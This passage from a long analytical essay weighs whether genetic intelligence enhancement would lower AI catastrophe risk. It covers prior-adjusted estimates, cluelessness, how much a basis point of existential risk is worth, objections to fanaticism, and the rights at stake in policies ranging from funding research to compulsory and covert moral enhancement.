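The centre of the prior matters even more. If the reversal test persuades someone to move it from zero to one basis point in favour of enhancement, the adjusted estimate rises from 0.12 to 1.12. This change adds eight times as much as the original estimate of 50 did. GiveWell admits that it is hard to justify any particular prior for a charity, because it is unclear which other projects to compare it with. A prior for strong enhancement is even harder to justify, because nobody has ever done it. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that such corrections are often unrealistic, and that it is a mistake to express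 all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays everyone nearby, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children people conceive. A descendant of one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way, and we have no reason to think either outcome is more likely. The two possibilities cancel out in expected value, so we can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

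In cases of complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that an action's indirect effects would be systematically better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. One example is a charity that distributes bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not cancel out.

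Some effects of enhancement involve only simple cluelessness. One particular enhanced child might found a reckless AI company, but so might the child who would have been born instead. The effect of a whole programme is a case of complex cluelessness. It might raise the risk because AGI research absorbs talent more easily, or lower it because a problem that allows only one attempt rewards careful thought. These considerations differ in kind, and one could be much more important than the other.

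This creates a problem for the prior centred on zero. Greaves denies that inconclusive arguments on both sides oblige anyone to think the two sides equally likely, so zero isn't automatically the neutral choice. Someone who can't choose a centre might instead keep a range of priors, which philosophers call imprecise credences. If the centres run from −5 to 5 basis points, and the original estimate is 50 with an error of 100, the adjusted estimates range from −4.9 to 5.1. The result is then a reason for enhancement under some of the priors and a reason against it under others.

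Greaves considers what a person in this position may do. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every prior, so the person may support enhancement or refuse to. On a restrictive rule, an option is impermissible if some alternative is better on any prior, so both choices are wrong. On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible, which at least explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

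She is not sure that the problem is as deep as it feels. Choosing a career, having a child and going to war all have the same structure, and people manage to decide. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) is more pessimistic and argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Nobody can find out whether helping the old lady will produce a dictator, but several of the claims about enhanced people depend on facts that researchers could study now.

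### What evidence would help

The most useful study would probably look at where very able people choose to work. Researchers could take a group selected for ability before its members chose careers, such as International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, and count how many now build AI, how many work on making it safe and how many do neither.

Tracing 2,000 medallists could be enough. Suppose 200 of them work in either building AI or AI safety. If medallists divide ten to one in favour of building AI, about 18 of the 200 should be in safety. If they divide five to one, about 33 should be. Chance would typically move the first number by only about four, so the study could distinguish the two ratios. It should also record when people chose their fields, since many would have done so before there were many jobs in AI safety.

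Comparing medallists with less exceptional mathematicians would test whether the share who choose safety rises with ability. Interviews with AI researchers could narrow the 4% to 40% range, though people don't always know why they chose their careers. To find out whether alignment absorbs talent less easily, one could follow researchers who moved between the fields and ask experts to compare what they achieved in each.

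All of this evidence would come from people within the normal range who grew up under different conditions. Enhanced people would choose careers decades from now, perhaps when safety work is better paid or AI systems do most research. A study of today's medallists would also be weak evidence about whether people with IQs of 205 would be wise.

Better evidence could still be very valuable. If the unadjusted estimate stays at 50 basis points, halving its error from 100 basis points to 50 raises the adjusted estimate under the sceptical prior about fourfold, from 0.12 to 0.5. Cutting the error to 20 raises it to 2.9, but leaves a 27% chance that enhancement makes a catastrophe more likely.

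## How much is one basis point of catastrophe risk worth?

Most of the estimates so far fall between 0.1 and 10 basis points. Whether that is a lot depends on what a catastrophe would destroy, and above all on whether people who do not exist yet should count.

### Lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, lowering its probability by one basis point prevents

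8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000

deaths in expectation. The 8.4 basis points of the worked example come to about 7 million deaths. The 0.12 basis points left after the sceptical adjustment come to about 100,000, which would still be a great achievement for a public health programme.

These figures are too high if some catastrophes would leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. Enhanced people could prevent only catastrophes that are decades away, so many of the people they would save have not been born yet.

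### Money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American government agencies use when they set safety rules. This value reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, or one basis point, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Removing one basis point of risk is therefore worth about $1,000 to the average American and $340 billion to the whole country, and removing 0.12 basis points is worth about $40 billion.

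Americans have paid much less than this in practice. Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that they gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is about $3,400 a person for 30 basis points, or $110 per basis point. The true price was higher, because giving up that output removed only part of the risk. Jones also doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount.

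He also models how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk. In the main case of his March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is hard to reconcile with a value of $1,000 per basis point, because ten years of such spending would cost the average person about $88,000 in consumption for a 33-basis-point reduction worth $33,000. The draft seems to compare the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of spending instead of ten. The $1,000 figure does not depend on this model.

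The value of a basis point depends on when the catastrophe would happen. Jones assumes that a 40-year-old has 40 years left and lowers the value of that person's life to $7.5 million for a catastrophe ten years away, when only 30 of those years would remain. By the same reasoning, a basis point of risk 30 years from now is worth $250 to a 40-year-old today, and one 40 years from now is worth nothing. Enhanced adults would appear in year 30 at the earliest. A selfish 40-year-old therefore has little reason to pay for enhancement, and most of its value has to come from people who are now children or not yet born.

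### Future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. He thought most people believe the opposite.

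*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates the value of reducing existential risk by counting future lives. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. A basis point is 10,000 times larger, so it is worth at least a trillion lives. That is over a million times the 830,000 lives it would be worth if we counted only the 8.3 billion people alive today.

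Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. But it assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, and that creating a good life is as valuable as preserving one. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can use the figure of 830,000 instead.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's view of value for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. One of his points in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* is that Bostrom must mean an absolute reduction in risk, not a share of the existing risk.

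Thorstad's more damaging point, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), is that a reduction in risk that looks tiny when measured over a billion years requires an enormous reduction in the risk of each century. He adds that people alive today have little influence over most of those centuries. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive every one of them to live all those lives. For even a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so, the risk must average less than about one in a million per century, but many writers persuaded by Bostrom's argument put this century's risk at 15–20%.

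This generation would not have to do all of that work itself. The value of removing one basis point of risk now depends on how safe later generations will be. If they were going to be safe anyway, the reduction would be worth a trillion lives.

### What later risks do to the value of a basis point

Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* answers this with a simple model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, which counts only if humanity survives that century, and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*. It then has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the next century and gaining *v* again, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth

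*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* raises the chance of survival by *d*, so

gain = *d* × *v*/*r*.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of human civilisation in expectation. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is then worth 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005 centuries, or about 18 days. If the risk is 0.2% in every century, the same reduction is worth 100 times as much.

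So the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less each basis point is worth. The earlier result, that a basis point has the same value whatever the baseline, holds when the value of survival is fixed. Here the value of survival falls as risk rises, because the same danger returns in every later century and shortens the expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

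More optimistic assumptions raise the value of a basis point by less than one might expect. If value grew steadily, so that the tenth century from now was ten times as valuable as this one, a basis point would be worth five times as much at a 20% risk per century. If value grew with the square of time, it would be worth 45 times as much. *High risk, low reward* also considers actions that lower the risk in every future century, as enhancement might if each generation were wiser than the present one. Lowering the risk by a basis point in every century is worth about five times as much as lowering it in this century alone, but that is still only three months of civilisation. Cutting the risk in every century by 90% would gain 45 centuries, but none of the estimates for enhancement is close to a cut of that size.

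Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay large. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Reducing risk by one basis point would then save only two or three million future lives, even if there were no later risks. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that humanity could still create immense value before it dies out. That is possible, especially if people settle space, but the population would have to grow very fast for as long as it lasted.

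### A short period of danger

The most important reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through that period, the risk might fall to almost nothing.

Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries, including this one, with a risk of *r* in each, and then drops to a much lower level *s*. A basis point of risk removed now pays off mainly if humanity also survives the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, after which it can expect about 1/*s* safe ones. The gain is roughly

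*d* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*/*s*.

The table shows what one basis point is worth under different assumptions, with ten billion lives in each century.

| Risk of extinction | Centuries gained per basis point | Lives gained per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 0.0005 | 5 million |
| 2% in every century | 0.005 | 50 million |
| 0.2% in every century | 0.05 | 500 million |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% | 0.13 | 1.3 billion |
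| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 0.8 | 8 billion |
| One in a million in every century | 100 | 1 trillion |

Counting every future generation, rather than only the people alive today, makes a basis point about six times as valuable in the first row and almost 10,000 times as valuable in the fifth, although this century is equally dangerous in both.

The possibility that the danger will be brief can dominate the estimate even if it is unlikely. A commenter on Thorstad's *Mistakes* gives at least a 5% chance to a future with a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk in each century after that. In that future, even with Bostrom's small population of a billion, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about 39 billion lives. Multiplying by 5% gives almost two billion lives, so the pessimistic scenarios in the other 95% hardly affect the total.

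Thorstad replies that the reasons for expecting safety are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would make the risk thousands of times smaller, as the argument requires. Better cooperation between countries is one possible mechanism, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as theirs do. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the danger to consumption, whereas the danger from AI grows with technology. According to Harris's summary of the paper, settling other planets would not help much either, because a misaligned AI could follow people there.

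In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger by managing the other risks. A commenter on Harris's summary complains that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another replies that the idea is "severely unproven" and that one paper cannot cover everything. Both have a point, but the omission is serious when estimating the value of enhancement. People who think humanity gets only one attempt at AGI have a natural reason to expect the danger from AI to be short, since a safe and very capable AGI might keep later ones under control.

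This reason applies to only some of the ways enhanced people might help. Solving alignment could end the danger, but a better ban on AGI research would have to hold in every later century. Unless somebody uses the time to solve alignment, the future under a ban looks more like one of the constant-risk rows. A basis point gained by solving alignment could therefore be worth hundreds of times as much as one gained through a ban.

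### Chances too small to count

All these values come from multiplying a small probability by something large. Some people think that a probability below a certain point should count as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, which is one basis point. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a far lower cut-off in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

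Bostrom also considers a future with 10⁵² lives, most of them run on computers, and gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right. Reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is then worth far more than saving a billion lives. Someone who acted on this would let a billion people die for a reduction so small that it would almost certainly make no difference.

But a cut-off gives inconsistent advice, because the size of a probability depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose an enhancement programme lowers the risk by eight basis points in total, through ten separate effects of 0.8 basis points each. Buffon would count the programme as a whole but ignore each of its effects. Similarly, a 20% risk spread evenly over a century is less than 1 in 150,000 on any one day, so a government that applied the cut-off to each day separately would never act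 on it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule of this kind depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

Seat belts raise the same problem. A belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a single trip, yet wearing one is sensible. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a belt as a way to reduce the overall risk from a lifetime of driving, and denies that this example justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. That is reasonable, but we then have to decide which risks to group together.

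*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better rule, which ranks an action's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. Splitting an outcome into parts then makes no difference. But the rule still has a strange consequence near the cut-off. If the cut-off is one basis point, a 0.99-basis-point chance of saving everyone alive is no better than a 1.01-basis-point chance of saving one person. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either recommends some equally extreme gambles or produces circular preferences.

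Beckstead and Thomas also show why this is hard to avoid. In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by a tenth of one per cent, so each seems well worth taking. After about 9,200 swaps, the chance has fallen to one basis point. After 50,000, it is less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

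There are three possible responses, all unattractive. One can be reckless and accept the last ticket. One can be timid and refuse some swap, no matter how much larger the prize or how small the extra risk. Or one can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. For example, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any certain finite reward.

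Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer for moral choices. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but notes that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

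Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns one way to avoid fanaticism, which is to hold that extra lives add less and less value as the world's total grows. On that view, whether to take a gamble today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing anyone does now can affect them. A donor might have to research ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, and he shows that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem or a worse one.

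Monton replies that people live only once, so they can't count on a long run of gambles to average out. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But in moral choices, he says, many people take many different gambles, and some of them will succeed.

### A small chance of making a difference

One basis point is a large probability by the standards of this debate, but small enough for Buffon's cut-off to matter. Whether the cut-off applies depends on what the basis point measures.

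Suppose enhancement would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.99%. Buffon's rule applies to the probability of an outcome, and both figures are far above its threshold of 1 in 10,000. Someone who follows the rule must therefore take the catastrophe seriously either way, and should prefer the lower risk. Only the difference between the two figures, which is the chance that the programme determines whether humanity survives, is as small as 1 in 10,000.

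A separate rule of ignoring small chances of making a difference would be much harder to defend. If 2,000 projects could each remove one basis point of risk, together they could remove the whole 20%, but nobody would start any of them if everyone followed this rule. By contrast, Buffon would ignore an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth, even if a single project could remove all of the danger, because the probability of the catastrophe itself falls below his cut-off.

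A cut-off on outcomes can still change the value of future generations. Suppose someone expects a constant 20% risk but allows a 1-in-20,000 chance that humanity will last a million centuries. With ten billion lives in each century, that possibility adds 500 billion lives to the expected size of the future, more than ten times what all the shorter futures add together. Buffon would ignore that possibility, but he would not have the same reason to ignore the 830,000 deaths, which depend only on a catastrophe with a probability of one in five.

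## Which enhancement policies would override someone's rights?

A government could speed up enhancement by paying for laboratory research or by ordering women to undergo IVF, but only the second clearly wrongs someone. Whether the benefit to humanity has to be weighed against anyone's rights therefore depends on how the government pursues enhancement.

A right belongs to a particular person, who can complain when somebody acts against it. Any such act infringes the right, even if there is a good enough reason for it. People can also object that a policy damages something valuable, such as human diversity or humility towards nature, without claiming that it wrongs anyone in particular. Those objections may be serious, but a government can weigh them against the benefits in the ordinary way, whereas rights are harder to trade off.

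| Policy | Whose rights could be at stake | Does it infringe them? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | People who supply the DNA data | Not if they agreed to this use |
| Letting parents choose | The future child | Only if the choice harms the child or closes off most ways of living |
| Lifting bans on heritable editing | The future child | Not by itself |
| Trying unproven methods on children | The child | Yes, if the risks are serious |
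| Pressing parents | The parents | Penalties do, neutral subsidies don't |
| Compelling parents | The parents, above all the mother | Yes |

### Funding research

Someone who believes that embryos have a right to life will object to much of this research, but that objection applies equally to ordinary IVF. People who gave their DNA to a medical study may also not have agreed to let anyone use it to predict intelligence, but researchers can avoid infringing their rights by asking them first.

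A more troubling possibility is that other people will misuse the results. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen grants that an authoritarian government would have more reason to impose reprogenetics on its people if the technology worked better. He suggests open research and many competing clinics, so that no single owner could control the genes of a whole population. Creating a tool that a dictator might misuse doesn't infringe anyone's rights, but the risk of misuse is a reason to build such safeguards early.

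### Letting parents choose

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Parents can take away choices, such as a religion or a career, before a child is old enough to make them. This right helps explain why parents may not refuse life-saving treatment for a child on religious grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) describes how Dena Davis and Nicholas Agar applied similar reasoning to genetic choices. Both think it is wrong to design a child to be deaf, because many kinds of life require hearing.

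The right to an open future seems most threatened when parents have a child in order to save the world. She would grow up knowing that they chose her genes for a task, and that some people thought human survival depended on it. Her parents might also have selected for an obsessive interest in mathematics. Even high intelligence may have drawbacks for her, since Agar doubts that an IQ of 160 is obviously better for a child than a more moderate one that makes it easier to fit in.

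Still, intelligence is useful in almost any career, so raising it probably gives a child more options than it takes away. Ronald Green, another philosopher, thinks parents may even favour athletic talent, provided the child can still decide how her life goes. Choosing a narrow obsession or unusual obedience would be much harder to defend. If parents gave a child ordinary high intelligence and then bullied her into alignment research, the bullying, not the genetic choice, would infringe her right.

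Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic design itself. A daughter who resents her upbringing can argue with her parents about it and come to see it differently, but the genes they chose for her will keep reflecting what they wanted, whatever she says or thinks. He fears that she would no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. He makes an exception for treating disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would have agreed.

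Defenders of genetic choice reply that parents also try to make their children into musicians or athletes, and that a designed child can still refuse. But a child taught the piano responds to the lessons for years, and a good teacher adjusts to her, whereas an embryo cannot respond. The objection is weaker when it comes to freedom, because a designed child is no less able to revise her genes than any other child. She differs in that another person intended her talents. That could damage her relationship with her parents, which would be a serious loss, but it isn't clear that it violates any claim she has against them.

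Disability-rights critics are concerned with people who already exist. Their expressivist argument is that rejecting an embryo because of a disability sends the message that it would be better if people with that disability did not exist. Adrienne Asch distinguished a woman who wants no child from one who wants a child but rejects this one because of a single trait. A campaign for cleverer children would send an especially harsh message to people with intellectual disabilities if it also claimed that humanity's survival depended on intelligence.

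Many philosophers answer that one can value a person while hoping that a future child will not share that person's disability. People who regard their disability as part of who they are may find this distinction hard to accept. An insulting message fails to show equal respect, but a private choice between embryos does not by itself deprive disabled people of anything they have a right to. A government that cut support for disabled people because their parents "could have screened" would infringe their rights.

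When parents choose between embryos, all the objections made on the child's behalf face the non-identity problem. If the parents had picked a different embryo, this child would never have existed, so she can't say that their choice made her worse off, unless her life is not worth living. But if an edited embryo would have become a child anyway, an editing error can leave that child worse off than she would have been, and she can complain of it. Objections based on rights are therefore stronger against editing than against the embryo screening on sale today.

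### Lifting the bans on heritable editing

Most countries prohibit editing genes for reproduction, either explicitly or by implication. The United States blocks it through a clause, attached by Congress to the annual budget since 2015, that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, in which he had tried to disable a pathway that HIV uses to infect cells. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

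In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, arguing that nobody could yet do it safely. The moratorium might delay enhancement less than it seems to. If strong reprogenetics needs another ten years of laboratory work, as in the earlier examples, a moratorium that stopped only pregnancies would end about when the method was ready.

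UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome gives a deeper reason for a ban. It calls the genome, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity, and warns that editing the genes people pass on could be contrary to human dignity. The strongest form of this argument is that people have equal moral standing whatever their talents, and none of them owes it to a designer. If some people begin to grade others and edit their genes before birth, everyone, including people who were never edited, may find it harder to believe in that equality.

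Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, replies that parents can make non-medical genetic choices without violating dignity if society sets limits. Under these limits, parents must not cause the child pain or shorten the child's life, act on a belief that some groups are inferior, or choose because they are unwilling to love the child they would otherwise have. For enhancements that alter a living person's genes, society must also be able to prevent unjustified effects on others.

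If the appeal to dignity is an argument about equality, it defends a value that belongs to everyone, and lifting a ban does not infringe any particular person's right. The declaration also states that research on the genome should not prevail over the rights and dignity of individuals, which is a stronger objection to compelling parents than to letting them choose.

Supporters of reproductive liberty think the bans themselves infringe a right. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents should be free to choose their children's genomes, much as citizens are free to speak. He lists six kinds of choice that a state could still restrict:

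- choices that are clearly very unsafe
- removing a core part of human nature, such as empathy
- choices that do extreme harm to other citizens
- copying someone's DNA without consent
- choices by parents who are severely incapable of judging them
- leaving a child permanently unable to communicate her state of mind

The exception for harm to others could create a problem for his view. His example is a child designed with a very high chance of extreme psychopathy, and he says that a modest cost to the public would not be enough to trigger the exception. Someone who thinks brilliant children would speed up AGI might claim that enhancing them does extreme harm to everybody. That claim would not meet his standard of clear, probable and large harm, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same uncertainty also prevents anyone from using the exception to require enhancement.

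### Trying unproven methods on children

A ban might be lifted long before anyone knows whether strong enhancement is safe. The first child to be enhanced would be part of an experiment she could not agree to. Parents may accept a dangerous treatment for a child who is very ill, because the illness is dangerous too, but an embryo that would probably have become a healthy child has no illness to justify the risk. If the method damages the child, she may live with the damage for eighty years and pass it on to her own children.

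Her parents' consent does not remove this objection, because the right belongs to her. The objection is even stronger if her parents and the researchers accept the risk mainly for humanity's sake, since she would then bear it for the benefit of others. Of the policies that leave parents free to choose, this one most clearly infringes a right.

Genomic liberty would not protect every such experiment. Benson-Tilsen would allow a state to forbid traits far outside the human range, and large genetic changes that nobody has shown to be safe. An average child who gained 50 IQ points would still be within the existing human range. A child seven standard deviations above the mean, which is the level he aims for in alignment research, would be at or beyond the edge of that range.

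The risk from AI also creates a temptation to hurry. A cautious programme might enhance a few children and wait until they were 20 before offering the method widely. At a yearly AGI hazard of 5%, that delay would cut the programme's benefit by almost two thirds. The sooner someone expects AGI, the stronger the apparent reason to experiment on many children at once.

### Pressing or compelling parents

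Some philosophers think parents have a moral duty to use reprogenetics. Julian Savulescu argues that parents should choose the child with the best chance of the best life. Jakob Elster proposes that they should choose the child whose life would maximise expected value in the whole world. If enhancement lowered the risk of catastrophe, Elster's principle could require parents to enhance a child even if she would be slightly happier without it.

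A moral duty need not be a legal one. In his early work, Savulescu said that the state should not coerce parents, though it might run persuasion campaigns like those against smoking. Robert Sparrow replies that campaigns and incentives are also a way for the state to control reproduction. He is right that these measures are not neutral, but some leave parents much more freedom than others. A voucher that parents can spend on any genetic service, or refuse, puts little pressure on them. A payment made only for raising a child's predicted IQ favours one choice, and a poor family may find it hard to turn down. A fine for refusing enhancement infringes the parents' right to decide.

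Compulsory reprogenetics would infringe more than one right. Reprogenetics begins with embryos in a laboratory, so a government would have to make women take hormones and have their eggs removed, and forbid them to conceive naturally. It would also need a policy for women who became pregnant anyway, such as punishing them, taking their children or forcing them to have abortions. Twentieth-century governments that sterilised people by force also said that society would benefit.

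Benson-Tilsen traces those abuses to the belief that some traits are good, that they affect everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure children have them. Anyone who reasons this way can easily justify coercion, because a benefit to a whole society will always look enormous beside one person's freedom. He compares this to speech, where some things are better to say than others and what people say affects everyone, but it doesn't follow that a ministry should decide what people may say.

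He supports enhancement partly to reduce the risk from AI, but he thinks that "almost regardless" of how much some genes would benefit society, the benefit doesn't justify making anyone have them. Society may hope for the benefit and make the technology available, but parents must decide. He accepts neutral vouchers but rejects vouchers for particular traits. He also gives parents a "very strong right" not to intervene in their child's genes at all. The only exception he considers is for conditions that would leave a child permanently unable to communicate her suffering, and he leans against even that.

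This position is consistent. A person can want more people to become doctors without wanting to conscript medical students. Genomic liberty even protects parents who enhance a child for the good of others, if they are well informed and a reasonable person would agree that this was their aim. But under genomic liberty, no one who is counting on enhanced children to avert a catastrophe can control how many there are or what their parents select for.

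### Compulsion in the name of survival

Other philosophers have argued that the danger of a catastrophe could justify compulsion. Their debate is mostly about moral enhancement, which would use drugs, genes or other biological means to make people more altruistic and fair.

Ingmar Persson and Savulescu began the debate over compulsory moral enhancement in 2008. They argued that technology gives more and more people the means of mass killing, and that cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to use those means, a population of billions would include some of them. The result could be what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. They concluded that moral enhancement, if it ever became safe and effective, should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the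 people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered critics by defending the claim that it is easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A person stays alive only while countless conditions all hold, so removing any one of them is enough to kill. Persson and Savulescu expected that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they listed artificial intelligence among the possible means.

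The philosopher John Harris was Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he called their pessimism about cognitive enhancement close to paranoia and interpreted them as wanting to put it on hold. He thought cognitive enhancement was a large part of moral enhancement, because people need to reason better about what is right. He also argued that nobody can be virtuous without the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person who finds cruelty unthinkable is no less free than one who is tempted by it. They denied wanting to halt cognitive enhancement, since scientists might need it to discover moral enhancement in time.

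In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese take Persson and Savulescu's argument as at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement while moral enhancement is a long way off, though they add that a delay could also hold back the research needed to create moral enhancement. This matters for AI because reprogenetics would mainly raise intelligence. If Persson and Savulescu are right about the danger, their argument for compulsory moral enhancement is also an argument against raising intelligence first.

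In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu applied the case for moral enhancement to climate change as well as weapons, and criticised liberal societies as badly equipped to deal with either. They defended compulsion again in 2013. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020) reports that their later work moved away from it. But they still held that preventing catastrophe can justify a loss of freedom. They imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and stop them from committing atrocities. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that such a machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims would justify its interference. *Reply to Commentaries*, by Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, adds that moral enhancement could sometimes be justified even if it undermined a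 person's autonomy.

Parker Crutchfield's *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, governments or other groups should give it to people without telling them. They might put it in the water supply, in childhood vaccines or in the air of public buildings. Crutchfield treats moral enhancement as a matter of public health, where officials may restrict liberty to protect a population, as they do with quarantine.

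Crutchfield then compares a secret programme with an open one. If people knew about the programme, some would avoid it, so it would be less likely to prevent the catastrophe. The government would have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused, and rich people could pay the fines. Others would suffer from knowing that someone had altered their moral character against their will. He concludes that secrecy is better for welfare, liberty, equality and fairness, but admits that openness is better for transparency and solidarity, and perhaps for trust.

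Crutchfield's claim about liberty is his least convincing. A secret programme needs no police only because nobody knows there is anything to resist. Its victims cannot ask for an exemption, sue the government or vote it out, and they lose these freedoms even if they never notice. Alexander Zambrano objected that covert enhancement undermines autonomy more than open enhancement does, and that it does not meet the usual conditions for restricting liberty in public health. Crutchfield rejected both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

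Crutchfield says that readers who cannot accept a secret programme of moral enhancement can reason backwards and conclude that making it compulsory was wrong. That is probably the best use of his argument, which is not meant to prove that moral enhancement should be compulsory.

His case also depends on an all-or-nothing choice, in which moral enhancement is safe and effective and humanity cannot prevent ultimate harm without it. Because ultimate harm would be indefinitely bad, no sacrifice to prevent it could be too great. When he relaxes these assumptions, he still prefers secrecy if the programme has only a 10% chance of working. If the chance is 1% or much less, he says, catastrophe may be coming whatever anyone does, and there should then be no programme.

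He also asks how likely ultimate harm would have to be before anyone began the programme. A 50% chance seems enough to him, but a 0.1% chance does not. These figures measure the danger, not how much the programme would reduce it. If the baseline risk were 50%, a programme that cut it to 49.95% would pass his test as easily as one that eliminated it. He can overlook the difference between these programmes only because he assumes that the programme works. Without that assumption, the indefinitely great harm of catastrophe would support any intrusion that made it even slightly less likely.

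In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, Vojin Rakić (2014) calls the pursuit of survival at any cost a bias. He opposes compulsory moral enhancement and proposes that people choose it for themselves. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) argue that survival is not necessarily the highest moral goal. They regard freedom as essential to being human, so a state that takes it away already inflicts some of the existential harm it claims to prevent. They also fear that compulsion could lead to a totalitarian government, which future surveillance might make very hard to remove.

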